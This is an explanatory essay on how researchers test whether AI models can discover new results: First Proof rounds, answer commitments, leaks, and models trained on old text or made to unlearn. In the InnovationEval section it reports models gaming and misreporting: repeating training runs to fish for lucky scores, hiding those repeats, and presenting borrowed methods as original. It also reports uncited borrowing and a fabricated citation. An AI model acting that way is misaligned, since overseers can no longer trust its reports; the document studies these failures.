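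In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. Access to the solutions can't explain such a high score if the tier includes a fair number of held-out problems. If a fifth of the problems were held out, a model that failed all of them could score at most 80%. The score doesn't show whether the model's methods came from published papers. Because the best model now solves almost every problem, the tier can hardly distinguish between later models, however well Epoch guards the problems.

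A private benchmark also becomes a little less secret each time evaluators use it to test a closed model, because they have to send the questions to the developer's servers.

### Ten lemmas and one week

Eleven mathematicians published the first ten First Proof questions on 5 February 2026. Most were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger papers that the mathematicians had not yet released. They had a proof of about five pages or less for each question, and believed that the answers had never appeared on the internet, in a talk or in any other public forum. The questions asked for proofs or detailed explanations, so a model couldn't succeed by guessing a number, but specialists had to check the answers.

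Anyone could try the First Proof questions with any model, and the models could search the web. The First Proof team released its answers on 13 February. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the team chose the one-week limit to keep people from solving the problems unaided. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, said that a week was less time than she and a coauthor had needed for her own problem.

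### Proving that the answer came first

The team posted encrypted copies of the answers when it published the questions. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It hides the answer until the author reveals it, and it stops the author from changing the answer in the meantime.

Suppose an author wants to commit to the answer "no" on a yes-or-no question:

1. The author announces that a secret number from 1 to 50 will mean "yes" and a number from 51 to 100 will mean "no".
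2. The author picks a number at random from the second range, say 73.
3. The author divides 2^73 by 101 and publishes the remainder, 48.
4. A week later the author reveals 73, and anyone can repeat the division.

No other number from 1 to 100 gives a remainder of 48, so the author can't switch to "yes" after reading other people's submissions. The author chooses the number at random because a reader could recognise the remainder if the same number were always used for "no". With a divisor as small as 101, a reader could still find the secret by trying all 100 numbers. Real schemes use divisors hundreds of digits long, which makes this search hopeless.

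An author can publish a proof in encrypted form and release the key later. Once the key is out, a dated copy of the encrypted file shows that the proof existed on that date. The author could not have swapped in a later proof by choosing a different key, because a short key has far too few possible values for a second one to turn the same file into a different readable proof several pages long.

Encrypting a solution in advance can settle who might have copied from whom, though it doesn't show that the proof is correct or that nobody else had found it. This was useful for problem 10, by the applied mathematician Tamara Kolda, because the best AI solution was better than Kolda's. Kolda's published solution is identical to the one encrypted beforehand, so readers know that Kolda did not revise it after seeing the model's. If entrants publish a commitment to their proofs before the answers come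 out, they can likewise show that they didn't copy the answers.

### What leaked anyway

Problem 1 came from Martin Hairer, a 2014 Fields medalist. It concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory whose samples are very irregular functions. Hairer asked whether adding the same smooth function to every sample leaves exactly the same events with probability zero, and the answer is no.

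Within days, people found part of the proof online. Hairer had overlooked a note on his website, and an internet archive had kept a copy. The note contained only a very short sketch, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted and wrongly described as a detailed proof.

The leak would have been much harder to detect if the model had used the sketch without citing the note. The leak also didn't guarantee a correct answer. In some attempts, the models started from a false statement about the measure and wrongly concluded that the answer was yes.

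The team had tried to prevent this. It tested about 20 candidate questions on commercial models and dropped any for which the models found an earlier answer that the authors didn't know about, but this screening missed Hairer's note. Like Hairer, Erdős had overlooked his own earlier work. He posed problem 333 after publishing a theorem that answered it.

Testing the questions risked exposing them, because Abouzaid and colleagues had to send them to the companies whose models they wanted to assess. They turned off the option to share their chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. The researchers read the terms as allowing OpenAI to keep a chat for longer if it has removed the link to the user, and Google to keep one for up to three years if a human reviewer has read it.

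A developer can store a chat without training on it, and a question reveals much less without its answer. The developer could still have a model practise on the question. An author who explains to a model where its attempt goes wrong may also reveal part of the proof. The team avoided this in its tests by giving each system one attempt and not replying.

### The first round

Kolda reports in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the public models the team tested solved two of the ten problems. The companies did better with their own systems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google DeepMind's Aletheia, the agent that had worked on the Erdős problems, apparently solved six, although experts disagreed about one, and that an OpenAI model solved five. OpenAI had also claimed problem 2, but withdrew the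 claim after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

The results were hard to compare because people had helped the models. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts, asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The editor's introduction to Kolda's essay calls this human input "strictly against the rules of the project". But Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues say in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that they did not enforce any rules on how people worked with the first set.

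Telling a model to return to a promising strategy takes mathematical judgement, even if the model came up with the strategy. Full transcripts would show how much that judgement contributed. OpenAI instead published prompts and examples meant to simulate its staff's interactions with the model, and acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

OpenAI was also still training the model during the test. James R. Lee, a researcher at the company, says the model could solve problems 9 and 10 when he first tried it. As training continued, it solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. OpenAI says the training was meant to make the model's reasoning more rigorous, and nothing suggests that the First Proof questions were used. But an outsider can't tell whether the model improved in general or was trained on the questions, and encrypting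 the answers doesn't prevent such training.

### Secret answers and published ideas

Problems 9 and 10, which the OpenAI model solved first, were both closely related to published results. Joe Kileel, who wrote problem 9, had published a theorem with two colleagues in 2024 about arrays of numbers with three indices, and problem 9 was the version for four indices. Kileel thinks a model that found and understood the paper would have had a "warm-start". The best AI answer had the same equations as Kileel's but a different proof that they worked.

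Problem 10 asked for an efficient way to fit a model to a large, many-dimensional table with missing entries. The two AI solutions used a shortcut that Kolda had not thought of, and they were similar enough to make her suspect a common source. A web search turned up a paper that contained the main idea and that neither solution had cited. When two models produce the same unexpected step, they may have learned it from the same text, or they may both have found it because it is the natural next step. The similarity is therefore useful evidence, but someone still has to look for the source.

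Published results could also lead the models to answer the wrong problem. Williams's problem was about a family of polynomials with no published solution. The models often replaced it with a simpler family and gave the published solution for that one. Such answers show familiarity with the literature but don't solve the problem.

### Tighter rules for the second round

The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some of the first solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done. They set up a non-profit foundation and redesigned the test.

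| | First round, February 2026 | Second round, May and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying questions on models beforehand | Chats kept for 3 or 30 days | Only services that keep no chats |
| Models allowed | Any, including unreleased ones | Only models public by 28 May |
| Who ran the models | Entrants | Organisers |
| Time limit | About a week | 24 hours |
| Human help during the test | Not checked | None |
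| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees for each solution |

The new rules removed the main doubt about OpenAI's first entry. Every model had to be public before testing began, and each system had one day to answer all ten questions, so developers had almost no chance to train a model between receiving a question and submitting an answer.

The organisers also asked the authors not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless the service kept no record of the conversation. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on those terms, so the organisers did not test the problems on it in advance. In April they tested the candidate problems on the other leading models and dropped two. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and for the other a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Both problems came from specialists who had solved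 them and believed the answers were unpublished, so even an author's word is imperfect evidence that the literature contains no answer.

Before the test, each author also described in writing the new idea in the proof, the overall strategy and how long the problem had taken. Without this record, an author who has seen a model solve the problem might decide that it was easier or less original than it had seemed.

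The entry rules kept some of the strongest systems out. To enter, a team had to submit code that called public models, and let the organisers publish all the code, output and logs. This excluded Google's Aletheia and the full, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). OpenAI was the only large company to take part. The other three entrants were academic teams that had built harnesses, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and have it or other models check the work.

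### Grading by referees

Thirty mathematicians helped grade the solutions, mostly during two days at Harvard in June. They saw the solutions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so they wouldn't know which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To decide whether a gap was minor, referees asked themselves whether they would trust another specialist to fix it without checking the result.

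| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as six or seven, because some answers were close to the pass mark. Errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil with no answer to problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved when used alone. ProofCouncil had done at least as well as that model on every other problem, so the organisers think it would plausibly have solved this one too. Momus's team reports that timeouts corrupted parts of its run.

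The scores measure correctness. The organisers told referees not to rate a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. A pass is therefore good evidence that the model could produce a proof nobody had published, but it doesn't mean the ideas were new.

Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved in a 2025 paper that a flat strip of paper can form a smooth Möbius band only if it is more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For Problem 2 of First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper strip with a surface made of triangles that change shape in a prescribed way, so that a model could not simply quote the published theorem. In the statement written beforehand, Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years.

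Three systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places, using the same terms and even the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA solution used the same labels and didn't cite the paper either. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited it only as background for a different part of the argument. Terms and labels are arbitrary choices, so sharing them is much stronger evidence of borrowing than sharing a strategy. The systems could download papers during the test, and the published logs may show whether they read this one or knew it from training.

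ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5 is the best evidence of originality from this round. The problem concerns an equation for a string shaken by random noise, with an extra push wherever it crosses zero. The task was to decide whether the string can have more than one long-run equilibrium. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil proved this by a different route and got a stronger intermediate result than theirs.

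All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and the organisers describe it as novel. It differs from the authors' proof, so even a leak of their draft would not fully explain it. Both proofs use a published tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, but in different ways.

ProofCouncil's solution to problem 3 included a result that the human solution did not. The problem concerns random variables that equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find the values of p for which every weighted average of these variables is at least p with probability p or more. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich had proved this for every p up to 10^(−46), using a connection to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. Referees thought the result for p = 2/k was new. Neither solution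 covers every value of p, so the "known answer" to a research problem may be partial.

No system made substantial progress on problem 4, a question about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to a paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the answer from it. The paper contains no such theorem. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, but was unsure whether they were harder in other ways. With only three unsolved problems, nobody can tell whether the systems failed because of that distance or because of some other difficulty.

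### The third round

The project repeated the test in October with ten new problems and five systems, all built on publicly available models. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems and that Astra alone solved seven. Each solved two more than in the previous round, if ProofCouncil's June total is counted as seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

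This time the organisers allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight. Referees scored attribution separately from correctness, so borrowing like that in problem 2 was visible in the results. They judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Since both systems used Astra, the difference suggests that some missing citations result from how people set up the model. A harness that makes a model look for sources and check them can add citations the model would otherwise leave out.

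Marks now ran from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could score less than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted answers to only five problems and got three right. It also reports that three of the five systems, including ProofCouncil and Astra, had web search. Those three systems' scores therefore measure what a model can do when it can consult the literature, as a mathematician would.

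### What ten problems can show

Ten problems give only a rough estimate of a model's ability. A system that solves seven could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. ProofCouncil's rise from seven to nine may also be partly luck. Even if its true success rate was 80% on both sets, it would solve at least two more problems in the second set than in the first about one time in five.

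The choice of problems affects the scores too. The organisers looked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight, and the models they tried in April solved none of the ten they used in June. Choosing problems this way made the test better at separating problem-solving from routine work, but a score of seven out of ten doesn't mean a model can prove 70% of the lemmas mathematicians need.

More problems would help, but they take a lot of work to produce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in February that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable questions a year. Each question also needs a complete human proof, a referee for that proof and several more referees for the AI solutions. Anthropic and OpenAI have helped pay for this work. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences says that their donations came with no conditions and that the board members received no pay.

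First Proof's organisers can use each problem only once, because they publish the solutions. They can therefore tolerate some leaks that would damage FrontierMath, whose problems Epoch has to protect for as long as it wants to use them. OpenAI received First Proof's second-round questions when the organisers ran its model, but the organisers published the questions and answers within two weeks, so it didn't matter whether OpenAI kept a copy.

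A problem set remains somewhat useful as a test for a while after its solutions are published. *Continual Graph Memory* describes a test of its system, Ansatz, on the ten October problems after the solutions had come out. The developers ran Ansatz offline and removed the problem authors' statements about their proofs from the input. Another language model then compared the results with the published answers, which is a much weaker check than having specialists review the proofs.

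A model working offline still has what it learned in training, so the October problems are a fair test only for models whose training ended before 14 October, the day the solutions appeared. First Proof plans to test later models on a new set in January 2027.

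## Asking a model to rediscover a result it has not seen

First Proof needs ten new proofs for every round, and mathematicians can supply only a few each year. Past discoveries are more plentiful, and their answers are already known. An experimenter can choose one, make sure the model has not been exposed to it, and test whether the model can find it. A success would be an independent rediscovery in the strict sense, which Feng and colleagues could not fully establish for the Erdős problems.

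Keeping the result from the model is difficult because current models have been trained on text about nearly every well-known discovery. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using models of the past to study the human mind, warns that telling a model to disregard knowledge from after a given date does not reliably remove it, especially when that knowledge has only a causal link to the question. For example, a model told that the year is 1928 might advise against buying shares without ever mentioning the coming stock market crash.

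Researchers have also tested models on results too recent to be in the training data, trained a model only on text that predates the result, and trained an existing model to forget the result.

### A training method from January 2026

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people have just published. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, and neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen it. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

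A model did not have to find SDPO itself, since any method with the same benefit would do. Epoch measured success as a share of the human improvement:

share = (score of the model's method − score of the existing method) / (score of SDPO − score of the existing method)

Sol's method reached 35% on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part within the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Epoch puts Fable 5 at 2%, which amounts to no improvement. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to, so Sol probably did not invent the method behind the best clean score on this test of invention.

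Both models described their work as more original than it was. Their write-ups barely acknowledged existing methods, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had started from them. Melanie Matchett Wood's point about missing citations depends on how often models leave out sources they have used. These two write-ups are clear examples, but they are too few to estimate a rate. The models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up left them out.

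### How the test expired

While Epoch was finishing its study, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's stated training cutoff is about three months after the SDPO paper came out. A cutoff date alone can't show that a model learned a particular paper, but both models also showed signs of having memorised details of this one. Astra searched the code it had been given for the term "SDPO", built its method from a partial version of SDPO and got the highest score of any model. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up or say that it had built on existing work. Anyone who saw only the score and the write-up could have taken this for the first real success on the test.

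Even when a paper was published after a model's training cutoff, the training data may include an earlier talk or draft. A memory test can also miss a paper the model was trained on, or wrongly flag one it wasn't. A reader commenting on *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that a chart counted Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper from December 2025, although Anthropic had released the model in October. A model that is good at guessing a paper's contents can look like one that was trained on it, so when a release date and a memory test conflict, the date is more reliable.

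A leak matters less for Sol and Fable 5 because they failed. Contamination can make a model look more inventive than it is, but seldom less inventive, so a failure is informative even when the data is not perfectly clean.

But the models Epoch tested may have failed because they had trouble making SDPO work, even when they knew what it was. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and it still did not match the published result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Suppose a model that knows the method gets it working in one attempt out of five. It would then fail four times out of five even if it could invent the method every time, so one failure is only weak evidence that it can't. To learn more about invention, Epoch would need a discovery that models can reliably reproduce after reading about it.

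### Questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used questions whose answers were not yet public. They gave an agent the main question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. It resembles First Proof, except that the questions in the shadow evaluation have no single right answer.

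One paper was about the personas language models take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The questions did not point to promising approaches. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for GPU time and full access to the web. It could not look up the findings because they weren't online.

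On a scale of 1 to 6, the authors gave the agent's two papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. Originality was not the main problem. The personas paper got its best mark, 3 out of 4, for originality, and the other paper got 2 out of 4, which matched its highest mark in any category. Both sets of authors said the agent's first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agent then tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too soon and wrote up the negative results. It had planned to explore the personas question for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults.

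The similar hypotheses are useful evidence for disputes like Mestre's. An agent with no access to the group's draft proposed much the same starting ideas as the specialists, so a match at that level can easily arise without a leak. This evidence is limited because the specialists wrote the question, which may have hinted at their approach, and judged the resemblance themselves.

The grading has similar problems. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to an equally good alternative. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think the papers were bad enough that bias made little difference. Bias would matter more for a better paper, which would need a grader without a competing answer.

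An unpublished question is uncontaminated only if the draft has stayed out of the training data. Kirgis and colleagues treat their questions as uncontaminated because the findings were not on the web. But researchers often write with AI tools, and both Buckmaster and Mestre had given drafts to them. A stricter study would record which tools the researchers had used and on what terms. The personas paper has since become public, so that question will soon stop being a valid test too.

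### Models that have read only old text

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. This test would stay valid, because the body of text written by 1911 is fixed. The same model could also attempt any later discovery.

Several groups have built models from old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest one they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, mostly in English. Other models have earlier limits. TypewriterLM stops at 1913, and Lüshi-1840 covers classical Chinese up to 1840. For a project called Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900, according to *Can an LLM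 Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*

Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on inventions like the helicopter, which Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, and Alan Turing's theoretical computing machine of 1936. So far they have tried a much easier test, in which they showed models trained on old text a few programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and gave them up to 100 attempts at writing each new one. The models did far worse than similar models trained on the web. Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. In one case, the example encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, although with 100 attempts a model could also find a one-character change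 by luck.

Hla's project comes closer to the 1911 test. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version of the model, says the model was trained further on physics texts and then on exercises about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This gives the model a lot of help, because physicists in 1900 faced many unexplained observations and didn't know which ones would overturn their theories, but whoever chose the exercises did. If the grading also favours answers that resemble the modern explanation, the training can teach the model that explanation.

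The wording of the 1911 question could give similar help. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the discrepancy. A prompt that mentions Mercury uses only facts from before 1911, but it directs the model to one whose importance became clear only later.

### How later text leaks in

Talkie, a model that Levine and colleagues trained on old text, is contaminated with later information, although they describe such models as "contamination-free by construction". When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, after the cutoff for its training text, and listed three of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

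Later text can enter the training data when a library catalogue gives a modern document the wrong date, or when a new edition of an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. The team built a filter to detect words and phrases too recent for the period, but it missed some later text. A physics textbook of 200,000 tokens would be less than a millionth of talkie's training data, but it could contain the whole theory that the model is supposed to rediscover.

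Scanning old printed pages can also let later knowledge into the training data. Conventional scanning programs make so many errors that a model trained on their output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer programs built on vision-language models are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts. The team therefore accepted less accurate text to keep those facts out, and is developing a scanning program suited to old documents.

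Researchers check such a cutoff by measuring how surprising a model finds events from different years. They give it a short description of each event and calculate

bits per byte = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ p

where B is the length of the description in bytes and the sum runs over its tokens, each of which had probability p according to the model. A higher value means that the model found the text more surprising. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the New York Times. For talkie, surprise increased after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

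*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces TypewriterLM, applied a similar measure to several such models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise began to rise around each model's cutoff. The paper also asked the models questions about the events. It notes that a correct answer about an event from before the cutoff doesn't prove that the data is clean, because the model may have learned about the event from a modern account that leaked into the data.

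These averages can show that most later text is missing, but not that all of it is missing. One leaked book on relativity would hardly change the probability a model assigns to text about the Korean War. Anyone who ran the 1911 test would need to search the corpus for the theory itself, its mathematics and its vocabulary. The people who build these models can do this because they hold all the pretraining data and know what to look for.

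A model's effective cutoff can also be earlier than its stated one. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested its model on year-by-year histories that scholars compiled after 1840. The model's surprise began to rise gradually before the cutoff, because most of its text on the period came from court chronicles that ended in 1820, and officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. People often write most about an event many years afterwards, so a corpus that stops in a given year has little on the years just before it.

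This would be a serious handicap in the 1911 test. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and began to extend it to gravity in 1907. He wrote both papers in German, and few textbooks would have covered either by 1911. Levine and colleagues chose mainly English text because they needed to understand the documents they were checking. A 1911 model built the same way would probably lack most of the work Einstein started from. If it failed, we would learn little about whether a model can make such a discovery from what physicists knew at the time.

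### How fine-tuning brings modern knowledge back

A model that has only been pretrained continues a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, and the usual fine-tuning examples are full of modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues therefore made talkie's first fine-tuning examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers to new prompts and trained talkie to produce answers that the judge preferred. Talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on the judge's five-point scale. In the last stage, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

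They acknowledge that this training made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After the training, a smaller version wrote in lists, like a modern website. The last stage also used text written by a modern model, which could have taught talkie modern facts as well as modern style.

A judge that scores a model's answers can pass on knowledge through the scores alone. Suppose a model trained only on text up to 1911 produces ten vague ideas about gravity, one of which involves curved space. If a modern judge gives that idea the highest score, training on those scores makes the model more likely to repeat and develop it. After enough rounds, the model might state something close to general relativity even though the theory appeared nowhere in its training text, but part of the discovery would have come from the judge.

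Levine and colleagues hope to use models trained on old text as judges instead. Another precaution would be to use modern judges only for tasks unrelated to the test, such as summarising a letter, and never for physics. That would reduce the leak, but the model being trained could still pick up the judges' preference for modern ways of arguing.

### Training a model to forget

The third approach starts with a modern model and removes one result from it. Researchers developed this technique, called unlearning, mainly to delete private, copyrighted or dangerous material. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using it to test whether models can make discoveries. (An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what depends on it.)

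Yang would remove the result together with its "forget-closure", which includes rewordings, supporting lemmas and any chain of facts that leads to the result. Experimenters would then check the model for remaining traces, for example by testing whether a little fine-tuning brings the result back. Finally, the model would try to derive the result again, and a proof checker such as Lean or hidden program tests would grade the attempt.

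The forget-closure, the set of material removed along with the result, is hard to define. In mathematics, every theorem follows from the axioms, so the experimenters have to decide where to stop removing things. If they leave the last two lemmas in place, the model only has to combine them, but if they remove every useful technique, it has less to work with than the original discoverer did.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, turned Yang's proposal into an experiment with 20 standard algorithms from computer science. They used three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and removed one algorithm at a time:

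1. They fine-tuned the model on refusals to answer questions about the algorithm.
2. They used reinforcement learning to reward answers that were readable and revealed nothing about it.
3. They included other mathematics and programming examples in the training to preserve the model's general ability.

The model then received a programming problem that called for the algorithm, with a time limit that ruled out much slower methods. It could run code, and after each failed submission a copy of the model tried to diagnose the mistake. For each algorithm, every model made 128 attempts without a hint, 128 with a general hint about the approach and 128 with a step-by-step explanation. The table gives the average success rates in per cent.

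| Model after unlearning | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, the three models found 11 of the 20 algorithms between them, most of them simple. All three usually rediscovered Kadane's algorithm, a few lines of code that find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. None found Strassen's method, which multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the obvious eight.

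The hints show more clearly than Epoch's test did whether a model lacked the idea or couldn't write the program. With a step-by-step explanation, Gemma used Strassen's method successfully in 88.3% of attempts, so it could write the program and had lacked the idea. But even with an explanation of Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route using every link in a network exactly once, no model succeeded in more than 18.8% of attempts. Failures on that algorithm without hints are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could invent it.

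A general hint led to at least one success on five of the nine algorithms that no model had found unaided. Qwen3-4B-Instruct never found the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest routes when some links have negative lengths, on its own, but it succeeded in 83.6% of attempts after a general hint. These are small models and textbook problems, but the results show that success can depend heavily on a short remark. It therefore matters a great deal whether the rumour about Navier–Stokes that reached OpenAI mentioned a smooth force.

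### Whether the knowledge has really gone

After unlearning, a model may still know a result but avoid talking about it. Zhao and colleagues say their method does not guarantee complete removal. They asked each model questions about the algorithm it was meant to forget, and on average 90% to 96% of the answers revealed nothing. Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes, in 28% of its answers. It also rediscovered that algorithm in 55.5% of attempts, though some of these successes may well have been recall.

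Even when a model's answers to those questions reveal nothing, that doesn't rule out recall either. The team used only conceptual questions about the algorithms to train the models to forget them, because training on programming tasks could have taught the models to refuse such tasks. A model could therefore stop explaining Kadane's algorithm and still remember the many programs it had seen that use it. Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed nothing about Kadane's algorithm in any answer, then produced a working solution in 96.1% of attempts. The algorithm is so short that the model could have worked it out by reasoning, but it could also have remembered it.

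In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models unchanged and only prevented them from writing the algorithms' names. Success rates fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points across four models, the largest with 31 billion parameters. They conclude that models rely too much on memory, using the name as a cue to retrieve the method. This is plausible, although the models still solved 92.5% of the problems at least once. The experiment also shows that performance can drop after unlearning even if the model retains all the knowledge.

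Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates after unlearning as rough upper limits, because leftover knowledge can only help. But unlearning can also damage a model's reasoning. Gemma's score on the 2025 AIME competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6% after the team made it unlearn an algorithm for reversing the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in file compression. Gemma then failed to rediscover the algorithm, perhaps partly because of this damage. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also failed after the same unlearning, but it lost only a few points on AIME, so its failure is better evidence that the algorithm is hard to find.

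### Choosing between the three

| | Recent or unpublished result | Only old text | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the answer can still get in | Drafts, talks and new training data | Misdated text, modern footnotes and modern judges | Knowledge that the model hides but still has |
| Main cost | A new discovery for each test, and thousands of dollars per attempt | Training a whole model | More training for every result removed |
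| Models it can test | The strongest, for a few months | Much weaker models built for the purpose | Open models, or a developer's own |

Recent and unpublished results are the best choice for testing the strongest models, because the experimenter doesn't have to alter the model. The test also guards well enough against contamination if the result appeared after the model's release and nobody shared a draft. Its main drawback is that it expires quickly. Epoch spent thousands of dollars testing models that their developers had replaced by the time the results came out, and it can't fairly compare their successors on the same task.

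Training a model only on old text should give the cleanest test in the long run, because researchers can inspect the whole corpus and keep improving the filters. For now, they can learn almost nothing from the results about models like Astra. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and estimated that they could collect enough old text to match the original ChatGPT. It would be unsurprising if such a model failed to rediscover a result. If it did succeed, that would be remarkable, and critics would be right to start by searching its training data for newer text that the filters missed.

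Unlearning takes much less compute than training a new model, and researchers can remove a different result from each copy of the same model. But it is the least trustworthy of the three, because a model may succeed by using leftover knowledge of the result or fail because the unlearning damaged it. Unlearning also requires access to the model's weights, so only OpenAI could use it on Astra.

A developer could do better by leaving selected results out of pretraining, which Zhao and colleagues suggest as future work. Training a large model for one such test would be far too expensive, but a developer that was going to train one anyway could exclude, say, 50 obscure theorems and test the model on all of them. Obscure results appear in few documents, so they would be easier to remove than general relativity, and their absence would hardly affect the model. The developer would also have to keep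 the theorems out of fine-tuning data and search results. It could publish an encrypted list of them before training to show that it had not chosen them afterwards.
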